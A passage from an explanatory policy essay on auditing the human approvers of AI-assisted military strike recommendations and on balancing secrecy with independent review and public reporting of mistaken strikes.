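The agency should therefore have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of approved cases as well as rejected ones. If they examined 200 of the 950 recommendations each unit approved, they would expect to find about one wrong approval in Unit A and 32 in Unit B. The agency could also plant errors and measure what share of them each approver catches. It should compare only approvers who handle similar cases, since one who gets all the doubtful files will look worse.

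Military units rarely have good data on whether a strike decision was correct. A photograph taken after a strike can show that a bomb hit the intended house, but not who was living there. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked Congress to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. If it isn't, it has no sound basis for judging its approvers by their override rates. Setting a target for the override rate would be worse, because approvers could reject weak-looking files just to meet it.

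### Secrecy and outside review

Governments have good reasons to keep some records secret. A detailed strike file can expose an informant or reveal how an agency tracks phones. Publishing a model's weaknesses could help an enemy exploit them. If an army announced that its software often mistook a certain decoy for a missile launcher, its enemies would soon use more of those decoys.

But secrecy also protects mistakes from scrutiny. In May 2023 an American strike in Syria killed Lutfi Hasan Masto, a civilian whom the military had misidentified as an al-Qaeda target. CENTCOM later admitted the error and said its investigation had found several things to improve. It also said the strike complied with the law of war, but that many of the facts were classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check the legal conclusion or find out whether anyone made the improvements.

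A reviewer with a security clearance can see the whole file without making it public. Inspectors general and Britain's Commissioner already work this way. The public has to trust the reviewer, which is harder if the government can dismiss that person. President Trump removed the Pentagon's previous inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, would make the reviewer's assurances more credible.

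Agencies can also separate facts that would help an enemy from facts that would mainly embarrass the government. American law already does this for waivers of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. The notice to Congress must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, but sensitive details can go in a classified annex. Agencies could divide a report on a mistaken strike the same way. The public part would state whether AI helped to select the target, whether its output was wrong, what evidence the approver lacked and what the agency has changed. The annex would hold the model's settings and the intelligence sources.

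Klasing's proposal for the annual casualty report would be a good start, provided the form allows three answers to the question about AI: "yes", "no" and "unknown". Al-Rawi's death would go under "unknown". If the Pentagon had to publish the number of such cases every year, it would have a reason to start keeping the records.
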